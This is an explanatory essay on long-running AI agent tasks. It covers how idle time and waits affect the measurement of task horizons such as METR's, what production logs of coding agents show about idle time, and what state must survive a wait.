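# AI agent tasks that run for days but need little work: waiting, persistence and the measurement of task horizons

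## Runtime, effort and idle time in agent tasks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Some agent tasks last for days or months but require little work. An agent that restocks a shop can place an order in a few minutes, then has nothing to do on that order until the goods arrive. An agent that does machine-learning research may write a training script before lunch and wait until the next morning for the result. Other tasks depend on a colleague's reply to an email or on the price of a flight.

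The usual measures of task length don't suit tasks that run for days but need little work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for instance, measures a task by the time a human expert takes to complete it, but that time can include waiting, such as when the expert orders stock and has to wait for the delivery. Waiting also creates a practical difficulty, because the agent must resume the task after days without activity. Both problems arise because an agent usually does nothing between steps.

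### The agent loop

An agent is built around a large language model (LLM), which continues a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. On its own, the model can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and a schedule.

Willison's *How coding agents work* explains how a model uses tools. The harness includes a description of the available tools in the text it sends to the model. When the model's output contains a tool request in the agreed format, such as a call to a weather service with the name of a city, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

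*TraceLab* (2026), a paper on the computing load of coding agents, defines a step as one model call together with the tool calls it produces. A request consists of the steps that deal with one instruction from the user. A session spans the requests and keeps the accumulated conversation, file contents and tool outputs as context.

The harness has to keep that context because, as Willison explains, the model retains nothing between calls. The harness therefore stores the conversation and sends all of it again with every call. When a delivery notice reaches the shop's agent on the fifth day, the model receives the owner's instruction, the order, the supplier's confirmation and the notice as one long text.

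On a long task, that text will outgrow the context window, which is the limit on how much text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic describes several remedies. One is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the history and then continues from the summary. The agent can also write notes to a file outside the window and read them back later. Both methods leave something out. If the supplier promised a refund for late delivery and the summary omits the promise, it will be missing from the model's context after the wait unless a note or a tool brings it back.

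### What happens during a wait

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's operation into an active state, which lasts from when it starts processing an input until it finishes the output, and a standby state, in which it awaits input without computing. A wait is a period of standby between two calls. A person waiting four days for a parcel feels the days go by, but the model only has a longer text after the wait than it had before.

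A model can learn how much time has passed only from its input. If the harness stamps each message with the date, the model can work out how many days have passed. Without a stamp, the same reply produces the same input whether it took four seconds or four days. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) call an agent's failure to allow for the time between messages "temporal blindness". Such an agent may treat an old observation as still true, or look up again something that cannot have changed.

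The simple loop does not apply to every design. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) describe today's agents as sequential (read, think, reply or call a tool, repeat) and propose a framework in which several strands of generation run at once over partly shared memory, so a model can take in new input while it is still writing. Most of the waits that matter here are far longer than the time a model spends writing, so treating them as gaps between calls is accurate enough.

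### Four quantities

Runtime is the clock time from the start of a task to its end, including waits. Effort is the working time a skilled human would need for the task, excluding waits. Idle time is the part of the runtime in which the agent is waiting and so neither generates text nor uses a tool. Active time is the rest of the runtime, and the active share is active time divided by runtime.

In the earlier shop example, the agent compares suppliers and orders stock, which is 10 minutes of work. It waits four days for the delivery, then updates the prices, which is another 5 minutes of work. If the agent works at the pace of a skilled human, the runtime is 96 hours and 15 minutes, or 5,775 minutes, and the effort is 15 minutes. The active share is 15 / 5,775, or about 0.3%.

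Effort and active time are equal in this example only because of the assumed pace. An agent that did the same work in 3 minutes would have an active share of about 0.05%, but the effort would still be 15 minutes because effort is a property of the task, not the agent.

The active share can also rise without any benefit to the user. OpenClaw, an agent harness, starts a scheduled turn every 30 minutes by default (every hour under some login methods). The 30-minute schedule produces 192 turns over four days. If the shop's agent spent 10 seconds of each turn looking for a delivery notice, it would add 32 minutes of activity, twice as much as the task itself needs, and raise the active share to 0.8%.

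Studies of logs from real systems measure active and idle time differently. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, divide the time attributed to model and tool execution by the lifetime of the session, which comes close to the active share. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), an analysis of agent traffic in Microsoft's office software, defines the idle gap before a model call as the time since the session's previous call. This gap includes any time tools spent running between the calls, so ten minutes of software tests would count as active time under the first definition and idle time under the second.

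Time spent in tool calls that only wait, such as a sleep command, belongs with idle time. A log that treats every open tool call as activity will wrongly record an overnight sleep command as hours of work. The same applies to a training run on another machine, whether the agent started it in the background or through a command that returns only when the run is over.

Chang and colleagues also want harnesses to recognise "waiting" as a third session state, alongside running and finished, because a waiting session uses no computation but must keep its conversation, its open terminal and the isolated machine on which it runs code.

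### Kinds of waits

Waits differ in what the agent awaits, and the other differences follow from that to some extent.

| What the agent awaits | Can it foresee the length? | Can it do other work? | What changes meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | Usually, from the speed of the first steps | Often, such as writing the analysis code | Little outside, though the run may crash |
| A reply from a person | Poorly; there may never be one | Only on parts that do not hang on the answer | The question may lapse |
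| A delivery | Roughly, from the supplier's date | Yes, the rest of the shop | Stock, demand, rival prices |
| A market move or other outside event | Seldom, unless it has a fixed date | Yes, if a tool keeps watch | The watched quantity itself |

*Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the source of all such waits as a gap between the time an agent needs to start something and the time the thing needs to finish. The two times are nearly equal in mathematics or plain coding, but the shop's order takes ten minutes to start and four days to finish. It may be possible to estimate the gap from the details of the action. One of the paper's examples is a command that downloads packaged software, which takes far longer for a huge package than for a small one. An average over past downloads would miss the difference, but a language model can read the package's name and look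 up its size. If an agent can estimate the gap, one well-timed check of whether the event has happened may be enough. Otherwise it needs either repeated checks, which programmers call polling, or a signal from outside.

Whether other work can go on depends partly on how one describes the task. The standard mathematical model of sequential decisions pairs every action with an observation, which leaves no natural place for a result that arrives days later. *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Time is divided into ticks, and at tick t the world is in a state sₜ and the agent chooses a set of actions Aₜ, which may be empty. The next state sₜ₊₁ depends on sₜ and Aₜ, and observations arise from the state with or without a preceding action. A pending order is part of sₜ and moves towards delivery even while Aₜ is empty.

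The shop's four-day delivery takes 5,760 one-minute ticks. Those ticks are all idle time only if Aₜ stays empty throughout. An agent that answers customers' emails during the four days may have very little idle time, even though the task imposes the same wait.

Cheng and colleagues grade situations by how fast information goes out of date. Regulations and published specifications change slowly or never. Bookings and forecasts change occasionally, and seldom abruptly. Stock markets, competitive bidding and live monitoring can change within seconds or minutes. After a four-day gap, an agent can still rely on a specification it read earlier, but it should confirm a reservation and discard an old share price. Rival shops' prices probably fall in the middle group, so the five minutes of repricing should start with checking them again.

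### How a wait ends

A timer, an event or a person has to restart a waiting agent. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) classifies uses of its coding agent, Claude Code, by whether a prompt, a time interval or an event starts the next round of work.

Sometimes the agent decides how long to wait. It may issue a sleep command with a duration it chooses, which is the method She and colleagues favour. Anthropic's manual for Claude Code describes another version, in which the agent ends each round by picking a delay between one minute and one hour, with short delays while a build is finishing and longer ones when nothing is pending. The agent can misjudge these delays, and so check more often than necessary or find out late that the wait is over.

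In other set-ups the harness ends the wait, so the agent does not need to estimate how long it will last. OpenClaw does this by giving the agent a turn every half hour. Claude Code supports background scripts that pass on each new line of a log, and it lets outside systems push failure reports into the session. These methods require the harness to still be running when the wait ends. Claude Code's session timers fire only while the program is running, and recurring ones expire after seven days, so they would not last through a ten-day delivery.

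Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* presents a mixed arrangement called SentinelStep, which breaks a monitoring task into the actions that gather information, the condition that ends the task, and the polling interval. The system estimates an initial interval based on the task (email gets a different interval from quarterly earnings) and adjusts it during the task. It also saves the agent's state after the first check and starts every later check from there, so that repeated checks do not fill the context window.

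Besides waking on time, the agent must manage resumption, which means taking up the task again with its goal, commitments and facts intact. Drift is a gradual departure from the assigned goal or from the agent's own earlier policy, as when a shop's agent told to make a profit comes, over some weeks, to give discounts to anyone who asks. A coherence failure is a break in the agent's understanding of its situation, as when it sends someone to shelve goods that have not arrived.

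### Real and simulated clocks

A test of a four-day wait takes four days on a real clock. Researchers often avoid this delay by giving the test environment a simulated clock that can jump ahead.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks in a simulated smartphone, gives the agent one tool that waits for a given duration and another that waits for the next notification. When the agent calls either tool, the simulation stops following real time and skips from one scheduled event to the next, so hours pass in minutes. While the model is generating text, however, the simulated clock advances by the time the generation takes, so messages can arrive before the model finishes, and a slow answer can miss a deadline.

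Other environments tie the clock to the agent's actions. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulated vending-machine business, each tool call advances the clock by between five minutes and five hours, and one tool skips to the next morning. In *AutoVend* (2026), another vending-machine simulation, the agent calls a tool named `end_day` when it has finished the day's work, and the prompt in the paper gives the run length as 180 days.

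Substituting simulated time for real time may make little difference to the model itself, since it learns of elapsed time through text and a simulated date reads like a real one. But during a simulated night, no computer restarts, no timer expires, and no supplier goes out of business unless a programmer has written that into the simulation. Runtime and active share also change meaning. The shop's order would still have a runtime of about 96 hours on the simulated clock, but would take perhaps a few minutes of real time. If each action takes a fixed number of simulated minutes, the active share depends on the numbers the designer chose as much as on the agent.

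## Should idle time count towards an agent's task horizon?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR intends this to measure work, which is a reason to exclude waiting time. It has told some of the people who time its tasks to exclude waiting, but has not made clear whether the others did.

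### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a second or two. One of the longer tasks, rated at eight hours, is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

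For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the work in the same environment as the agents. It sets the length of a task at the geometric mean of their successful times. One very slow time raises the geometric mean less than it raises the ordinary average. If three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours, and the ordinary average is 4 hours 40 minutes.

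Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each agent, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

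Whether waiting counts towards task length also affects an agent's predicted chance of success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average slope, β, on these tasks at roughly 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a 2-hour horizon would then have a 65% chance of success on a 1-hour task and a 23% chance on an 8-hour task. A task with one hour of work and a 7-hour training run could be recorded as either length, depending on whether the wait is counted.

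### What the figure describes

METR says that the time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run without help, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In a later post for METR, one of the paper's main authors called it the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" excludes work that many people could share, so METR regards a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

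In forecasting when agents would reach a horizon of one month, Kwa and colleagues at METR also counted effort rather than elapsed time. They took a month to be 167 working hours because people cannot work around the clock. A calendar month has about 730 hours, so this convention leaves out more than 560 hours of nights, weekends and other time off.

Estimated horizons have grown quickly and become less precise. The 2025 paper reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human completion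 times for those tasks are more often guesses. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR extended the range on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They described these models as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The lengths of these very long tasks are estimates, and anyone estimating how long a person would need for a project of several weeks has to decide whether to count the nights spent waiting for results.

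### Whether the human's clock runs during a wait

METR told its task testers not to count idle time. Before it used a task from an outside contributor, it normally wanted someone other than the task's author to try it and look for faults. In its instructions for testers, *Quality Assurance*, METR asks them to keep a timer and stop it during breaks. If a long-running program such as model training blocks all progress, the tester should "pause the timer while you wait for it to finish". Under this rule, one hour of work around a 7-hour training run counts as a 1-hour task. A tester who writes other code while the model trains keeps the timer running.

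Most of the task lengths come from the times of a different group, the paid baseliners. Kwa and colleagues report that METR recorded these baseliners' screens and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners, but not whether the clock stopped while a program ran. If it kept running, a baseliner had a reason to train a smaller model or test on less data, so the timing rule could have affected how people worked as well as the times recorded. The seven machine-learning tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark avoid this problem because each has a fixed length of eight hours, in which baseliners had to achieve as much as they could.

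One data set may therefore mix both conventions. In the 2025 paper, 148 of 169 tasks had human baselines, and the researchers estimated the lengths of the other 21, partly from testers' runs. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes an example from HCAST, the benchmark that supplied most of the tasks longer than a minute. No baseliner succeeded at the contributor's task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by the contributor's own playtester. If the playtester paused the timer during waits, as instructed, that task's length excludes them, while the length of a task timed by baseliners may include them. The contributor was more worried that both of them earned more if the reported hours were higher. However, leaving out the estimated tasks hardly changed METR's main result.

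The effect on METR's trend depends on which tasks contain the waits. If waiting added the same proportion to every task, all the horizons would be too long by the same factor, and their doubling time would be unchanged. The trend could be distorted if waits were concentrated in the long tasks, which is likely, because a training run does not fit into a five-minute task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) gives an idea of the sizes involved. When the reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed attempts, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

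Whether idle time counts probably matters little for METR's task suite of 2025 and early 2026, because the tasks leave little room for long waits. Most of the environments change only when the agent acts on them, and none of the tasks requires a conversation with a person, so the agent never has to wait for someone to reply. METR also sets a time limit on each run and estimates that about 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, so a task that involved waiting three real days for a delivery would not fit. METR's horizons are therefore evidence about more or less continuous work, and they do not show how an agent with a 12-hour horizon would manage 12 hours of work spread over two months.

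### Four tasks under different measures

A measure designed for waiting tasks could count effort, runtime, the number of waits, or all three side by side. The table gives all three for four tasks, assuming that the agent works at a human pace, the restocking consists of one order and one delivery on each of the six days, and a message wakes the agent when the refund arrives.

| Task | Effort | Runtime | Waits | Active share |
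|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging without a break | 8 hours | 8 hours | 0 | 100% |
| Work around a 7-hour training run | 1 hour | 8 hours | 1 | 12.5% |
| Ordering and restocking over 6 days | 30 minutes | 144 hours | 6 | 0.3% |
| Watching for a refund for 3 days, then acting on it | 5 minutes | 72 hours 5 minutes | 1 | 0.1% |

The debugging ranks first by effort, far ahead of the other tasks, and the refund ranks last. By runtime, the restocking ranks first and the refund second, while the debugging ties with the training run. The restocking also ranks first by waits, and the debugging ranks last.

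### Effort only

The argument for counting only effort is that waiting does not make a task harder. A seven-hour training run is no harder for an agent than a one-hour run if the script and the analysis are the same. Moving the seven-hour run to a processor half as fast would raise the task's total time from 8 hours to 15 without changing anything the agent has to know or do. If METR counted the wait, slow equipment would make an agent look more capable.

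METR has found a similar problem with video, where questions about long videos are only a little harder than questions about short ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On another benchmark, which marks the parts of each video that are relevant to the question, METR ran GPT-4o-mini and found no clear link between its success and the length of those parts. METR suspects that the number of steps needed for an answer does not grow with the length of the video, and it warns against using these lengths to measure ability. Runtime may have the same problem, since three days of waiting for a refund may add no steps to a task.

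Waiting is only partly like watching a video, because prices change and people forget what they agreed to during a wait, while a video stays the same. Two tasks that take the same effort can also differ greatly in how much the agent must remember. Thirty minutes of ordering in one sitting requires no memory beyond the conversation. If those thirty minutes are spread over six visits on six days, the agent must know at each visit which orders are outstanding, what the supplier promised and which prices are out of date.

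Kwa and colleagues have some evidence on how much time such knowledge saves. They gave problems from one of METR's own software projects to outside contractors and compared their times with those of the project's maintainers. Only four problems had times for both groups, and on those the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors' times also predicted the agents' success better than the maintainers' did. An agent that loses its notes during a wait is in the contractors' position. The effort needed to finish the task therefore depends on whether the agent's memory survived the wait, so a single figure for the task is not enough.

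The same researchers tested whether anything besides length makes tasks harder. They scored tasks on 16 "messiness" features, one of which is an environment that changes in important ways even if the agent does nothing. Each additional feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points from the rate predicted by the task's length. This supports the view that effort alone does not capture how hard a task is, but the result combines all 16 features, so it does not show how much of the drop comes from changing environments. Another feature was real-time coordination, and monitoring a training run counted towards it only if the task required several runs in parallel.

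Effort is a particularly weak guide to difficulty for tasks that need only a few minutes of work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how human time translates into difficulty for AI. Estimated difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The refund task and the restocking task, at 5 and 30 minutes, both lie in the flat range. If one is much harder than the other, the waits are probably the reason.

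### Runtime

Operators need to know a task's runtime because it determines when the result will be ready, how long the harness has to stay up, and how long the agent may act before somebody checks what it has done. Runtime is also easy to measure, since it requires two timestamps and no human baseliners. A longer runtime gives the world more time to change and the agent more chances to drift, even though waiting is not work.

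Runtime is a poor measure of an agent's ability. Suppose a developer announces that its model worked on a software project for 30 hours. If the model was active throughout and worked five times as fast as a person, it did what would take a person 150 hours. If it worked at the same speed but spent 27 of the 30 hours waiting for tests and training runs, it did what would take a person 15 hours. If it repeated a failing test all night, much of its activity achieved nothing. Readers cannot tell from the announcement alone which of these happened.

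A runtime of 30 hours is not better than a time horizon of 12 hours, either. METR's figure is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, whereas a developer can announce its best run. Comparing runtimes also favours slower models. A better model that finished the same project in 10 hours would have a shorter runtime, and sleeping for an hour after each step would make a model's runtime longer.

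Fixing the waits in advance could solve part of this problem. A benchmark could set the delivery at four days and the training run at seven hours for every agent, then report a reference worker's runtime instead of the agent's own. An agent would no longer get extra credit for using slow tools. But the designer could still raise every agent's score by making the delivery take eight days.

### Waits or decisions

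Another option is to count events instead of hours. In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, says that the number of actions a task requires is one intuition for what the time horizon is meant to capture. Rein considers it a reasonable alternative and expects it to correlate with human time, but calls it "mushy" and harder to estimate. For tasks with long gaps, the number of waits may be the more useful count, because the agent has to resume after each wait and can make mistakes when it does. The speed of the tools does not affect that number.

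It is unclear what counts as one wait. The refund task has one wait if a message wakes the agent. If the harness instead starts the agent every half hour to look at the account, the agent makes 144 checks in three days. If each check counted as a wait, an agent that checked every minute would appear to be doing a much harder task. A sensible rule would leave out checks that find nothing and count only the wake-ups at which the agent has to resume the work using what it knew before.

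METR's remark about the thousand mathematics problems applies to the opposite case, where a series of separate jobs looks like one long job. The restocking task is six five-minute tasks if each day's order depends only on that day's empty shelves, but it is one task with six waits if Tuesday's order has to allow for Monday's late delivery and for a discount the supplier has promised on the third order.

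Even with good rules for counting waits, their number is not enough on its own. Eight hours of debugging with no waits would score zero, lower than a five-minute job that involves waiting for a refund. The count also treats all waits as equal, although it is easier to resume work after an overnight training run that leaves every file in place than after a week of negotiations with a supplier. Counting decisions would measure the debugging better, but someone would have to decide whether rereading a log and changing one line is one decision or five.

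### How failures add up over many waits

The main reason to count waits is that small risks compound. Let q be the probability that an agent resumes correctly after one wait. If the resumptions are independent, the probability that it resumes correctly after all k waits is qᵏ.

| Waits | q = 0.99 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 6 | 94% | 74% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% |

The two agents are hard to tell apart after one wait, but after 30 the better one succeeds more than three times as often. The chance of success falls to one half after log 0.5 / log q waits, which is about 69 for the better agent and between 13 and 14 for the other. A test with only one or two waits would need many runs to detect this difference, which decides the outcome in a shop with daily deliveries.

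A similar formula appears in the debate about METR's curve. METR credits the philosopher Toby Ord with observing that success on a long task may be the product of successes on many steps, which would imply an exponential curve instead of a logistic one. In that account, the steps are pieces of work, and longer tasks have more of them. Waiting can add chances to fail without adding work.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in several ways. One is that agents can notice and repair their errors. Suppose an agent with q = 0.95 catches four out of five of its bad resumptions before they do harm, perhaps because it rereads the supplier's emails before ordering. Its effective q is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and its chance of success over 30 waits rises from 21% to 74%. Kwa and colleagues saw signs that this ability improved between two OpenAI models. GPT-4 kept repeating an action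 that had not worked in 12 of its 31 failed runs, compared with only 2 of 32 for the later o1. Those runs involved continuous work, though, and an agent that gets an error message can notice its mistake more easily than one whose summary has left out a promise without any warning.

Errors can also have a common cause. If the harness writes summaries that always drop delivery dates, the agent will fail on most tasks where delivery dates matter and do well on the rest. If q is 1 on 90% of tasks and 0.5 on the other 10%, the average q is still 0.95, but the average chance of getting through 30 waits is almost exactly 90%, because all the failures fall on the same 10% of tasks. When q varies between tasks and k is greater than 1, the average of qᵏ is always higher than the average q to the power k.

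METR's results show this kind of clustering in ordinary work. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Mixed results would have been much more common if each attempt had been a series of independent risks of the same size. Waits may well produce the same pattern. If they do, knowing which kinds of wait an agent cannot handle would be more useful to a user than knowing its average q.

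Dependence can also make things worse. A wrong note that the agent writes on the second day can mislead it on the third, and a longer history means more compaction and more information that could be lost. If q fell steadily from 0.99 at the first wait to 0.95 at the thirtieth, the chance of getting through all thirty would be about 40%. Someone who measured q on the first wait and applied the formula would expect 74%.

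### Several figures side by side

A report could give all three numbers, listing the restocking task as "30 minutes of effort, 6 days, 6 waits". An operator could then use the runtime for planning, and a researcher could see whether an agent fails because the work is hard or because it loses track of what it was doing.

The drawback of reporting three numbers per task is that there is no longer a single scale. METR's horizon became widely known because it puts models from 2019 onwards on one line. Three numbers do not give a ranking unless someone decides how many waits are worth an hour of work, and developers can advertise whichever number looks best.

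One way to keep a single model is to add waits to METR's equation as a separate term:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t) − γ · k)

Here t is effort only, k is the number of waits, and γ measures how strongly each wait reduces a given agent's chance of success. With γ = 0.05, six waits would reduce an even chance to 43%. With γ = 0, waits would not matter and the present equation would be enough. Estimating γ from data would show how much a wait should count, and h would still be the horizon for work without waits. A term for the logarithm of runtime could be fitted in the same way, and METR already has a test for whether such a quantity deserves its own horizon. When it compared domains, it left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope β below 0.25, because task length then predicted success too weakly.

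The obstacle is a shortage of suitable tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the suite had about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks. METR's main writer on the method's limits thought this was too few to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. The tasks also contain hardly any long waits from which to estimate γ, so adding more of the same kind would not help. It would help to have pairs of tasks with identical work, one done in a single sitting and one with gaps between the steps, so that any difference in success comes from the gaps. A simulated clock would make such pairs practical to run.

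Until such data exist, effort is the best headline figure, because it is the only one of the three that slow tools and frequent checks cannot inflate. For tasks with long gaps, reports should also give the number of waits and the runtime. An agent with a 12-hour horizon can easily handle each five-minute visit to the shop, but its horizon doesn't measure whether it will still remember the supplier's discount on the sixth day.

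## How long deployed agents sit idle, and what must survive the gap

Logs from deployed coding agents show that the agents are often idle, mostly because they are waiting for their users. The logs contain little evidence about waits of several days, but they are more useful for showing what a harness must preserve while an agent is idle.

### Idle time in production logs

Chang and colleagues analysed one day of traffic from three deployed applications: a coding agent (35,037 sessions), a question-answering agent that searches the web (141,376) and an office agent similar to OpenClaw (2,386). They report idle time only for the coding agent. In the median session, a model or tool was running for 20% of the session's lifetime, and in 70% of sessions for less than half of it. Idle gaps ranged from seconds to whole nights, and most lasted 1 to 10 minutes.

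The 20% figure mixes several kinds of wait. A session may pause until the user approves an action, until another agent returns its result, or until the user, who already has an answer, asks for something else. In the last case, no task is under way. Suppose a developer asks for a repair at 17:50, gets it at 18:00, and at 9:00 the next morning asks for another that also takes 10 minutes. The session lasts 15 hours 20 minutes and has an active share of about 2%, although neither repair involved any waiting.

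The figure also misses some waiting that is part of tasks, because it counts time in tools as execution. In the paper's laboratory tests, a machine-learning research agent spent 90% of its time running experiments, and all of that time would count as execution. A 24-hour trace is also too short to contain a four-day wait.

*TraceLab* separates time spent waiting for the user from time spent running tools. It covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex over about eight months. Waiting for the user's next message took 92.3% of all session time, tools took 4.8% and the model's own output took 3.3% (these categories overlap slightly). Much of the waiting came from a few sessions that users left open for hours or days, so the mean session lasted 8.2 hours and the median 5 minutes. When the researchers capped each gap at one hour, the share spent waiting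 for users fell to 64.3%.

The typical session differs between the two samples. In at least half of the TraceLab sessions, the user made only one request, so there was no gap between requests. In the other trace, which covers only one product on one day, the median session was idle for 80% of its lifetime. The developers in TraceLab used the agents for research projects and may work differently from other users, or the other product may keep sessions alive for longer after the last answer.

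TraceLab counts most waits that come from the task itself as tool time. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. For Codex, a tool that waits for a running command or sends input to it accounted for 304 of the 342 hours of timed tool execution. These waits took at most about 5% of session time. The users' share may include others, because SyFI TraceLab, the project's public site, defines human time as everything between the previous event and the user's next message. If a developer has the agent start a training run in the background and asks about it the next morning, the whole night counts as human time.

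### How long agents work between human turns

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the stretches of work between these gaps, timing each turn from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled and because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

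The clock measures elapsed time, so it includes the time tools take to run within a turn. A 45-minute turn could be 45 minutes of editing, or 5 minutes of editing and a 40-minute test suite. The clock excludes everything after the agent stops, so if a user takes until the next day to answer a question, one long task appears as two short turns. Claude Code often stopped to ask such questions. When it stopped on its own, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval. Users also cut some waits short, and 17% of their interruptions came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

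Neither data set gives a time horizon. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, because the length of a turn also depends on the speed of the model and the user's computer.

To calculate a horizon from logs, a researcher would need to know how long each task would take a skilled person and whether the agent succeeded. A language model may be able to estimate the human time. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a model did this from agent transcripts, and its answers were on average within a factor of two to three of 34 estimates by METR's staff. But even if researchers could reliably judge every outcome, the logs would cover only the tasks that users chose to hand over. If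 users avoid tasks that they expect the agent to fail, the logs will make the horizon look longer than it is.

### What an agent needs when it wakes

If the shop's agent orders stock on Monday for delivery on Friday, it will need more than a record of the order to resume correctly.

| What must survive | Example in the shop | Where it is usually kept |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and the owner's rules | Restock at a profit, and ask before spending over $500 | The first messages, or a file of instructions |
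| Promises | The supplier's refund for late delivery; two items reserved for a customer | The conversation, or notes |
| Pending events and due dates | Delivery by noon on Friday | A timer or trigger, and notes |
| The conversation history | Why the agent rejected a cheaper supplier | The saved session |
| Files | A half-edited price list | The disk |
| Running processes | A script that watches the delivery page | The computer's memory |

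On Friday, a timer or a delivery notice starts the agent's next turn. The model has to work out from the saved conversation, or a summary of it, what it was doing, what it still has to deliver and to whom, and which facts may be out of date. It may have to reopen files or restart a script before it can act.

Chang and colleagues distinguish state that the system can rebuild after a wait from state that must survive it for the agent to continue correctly. The main example of the first kind is the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from the model's processing of the conversation so that it does not have to process the whole text again at every call. In the coding agent's deployment, the cache expired after five minutes, while most gaps lasted 1 to 10 minutes. It expired at least once in 59.4% of sessions, and the researchers attribute 31.5% of the estimated model cost to these expiries.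 The second kind includes files, installed programs and actions in the outside world, such as a sent email, which the agent must not repeat by accident.

### Saved sessions and repeated actions

The most direct way to preserve a conversation is to save every event outside the harness, the program that runs the agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that originally kept the conversation log, the harness and the agent's working files in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic's engineers then moved the log out of the container. The harness now writes each event to the log, and after a crash a new harness fetches the log and continues from the last event. If the container holding the files fails, the model receives an error message and can request a new container, but work that existed only in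 the old one may be lost.

If the harness crashes after sending an order but before recording the reply, the log shows an order without a confirmation, and the agent cannot tell from it whether the order went through. Ordering again may give the shop twice the stock, but doing nothing may leave the shelves empty.

Li (2026) studied this uncertainty in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using timeouts rather than restarts. Agents carried out tasks with six simulated services, including billing and email, in 25,930 runs. In some runs, a request timed out even though the service had carried it out, and the agent could confirm this in the service's records. Leading models told to act exactly once repeated the action in only 0.5% of these runs. In other runs, the first request was still on its way when the same models checked the records. They found nothing and tried again, and 56% of these runs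 ended with a duplicate.

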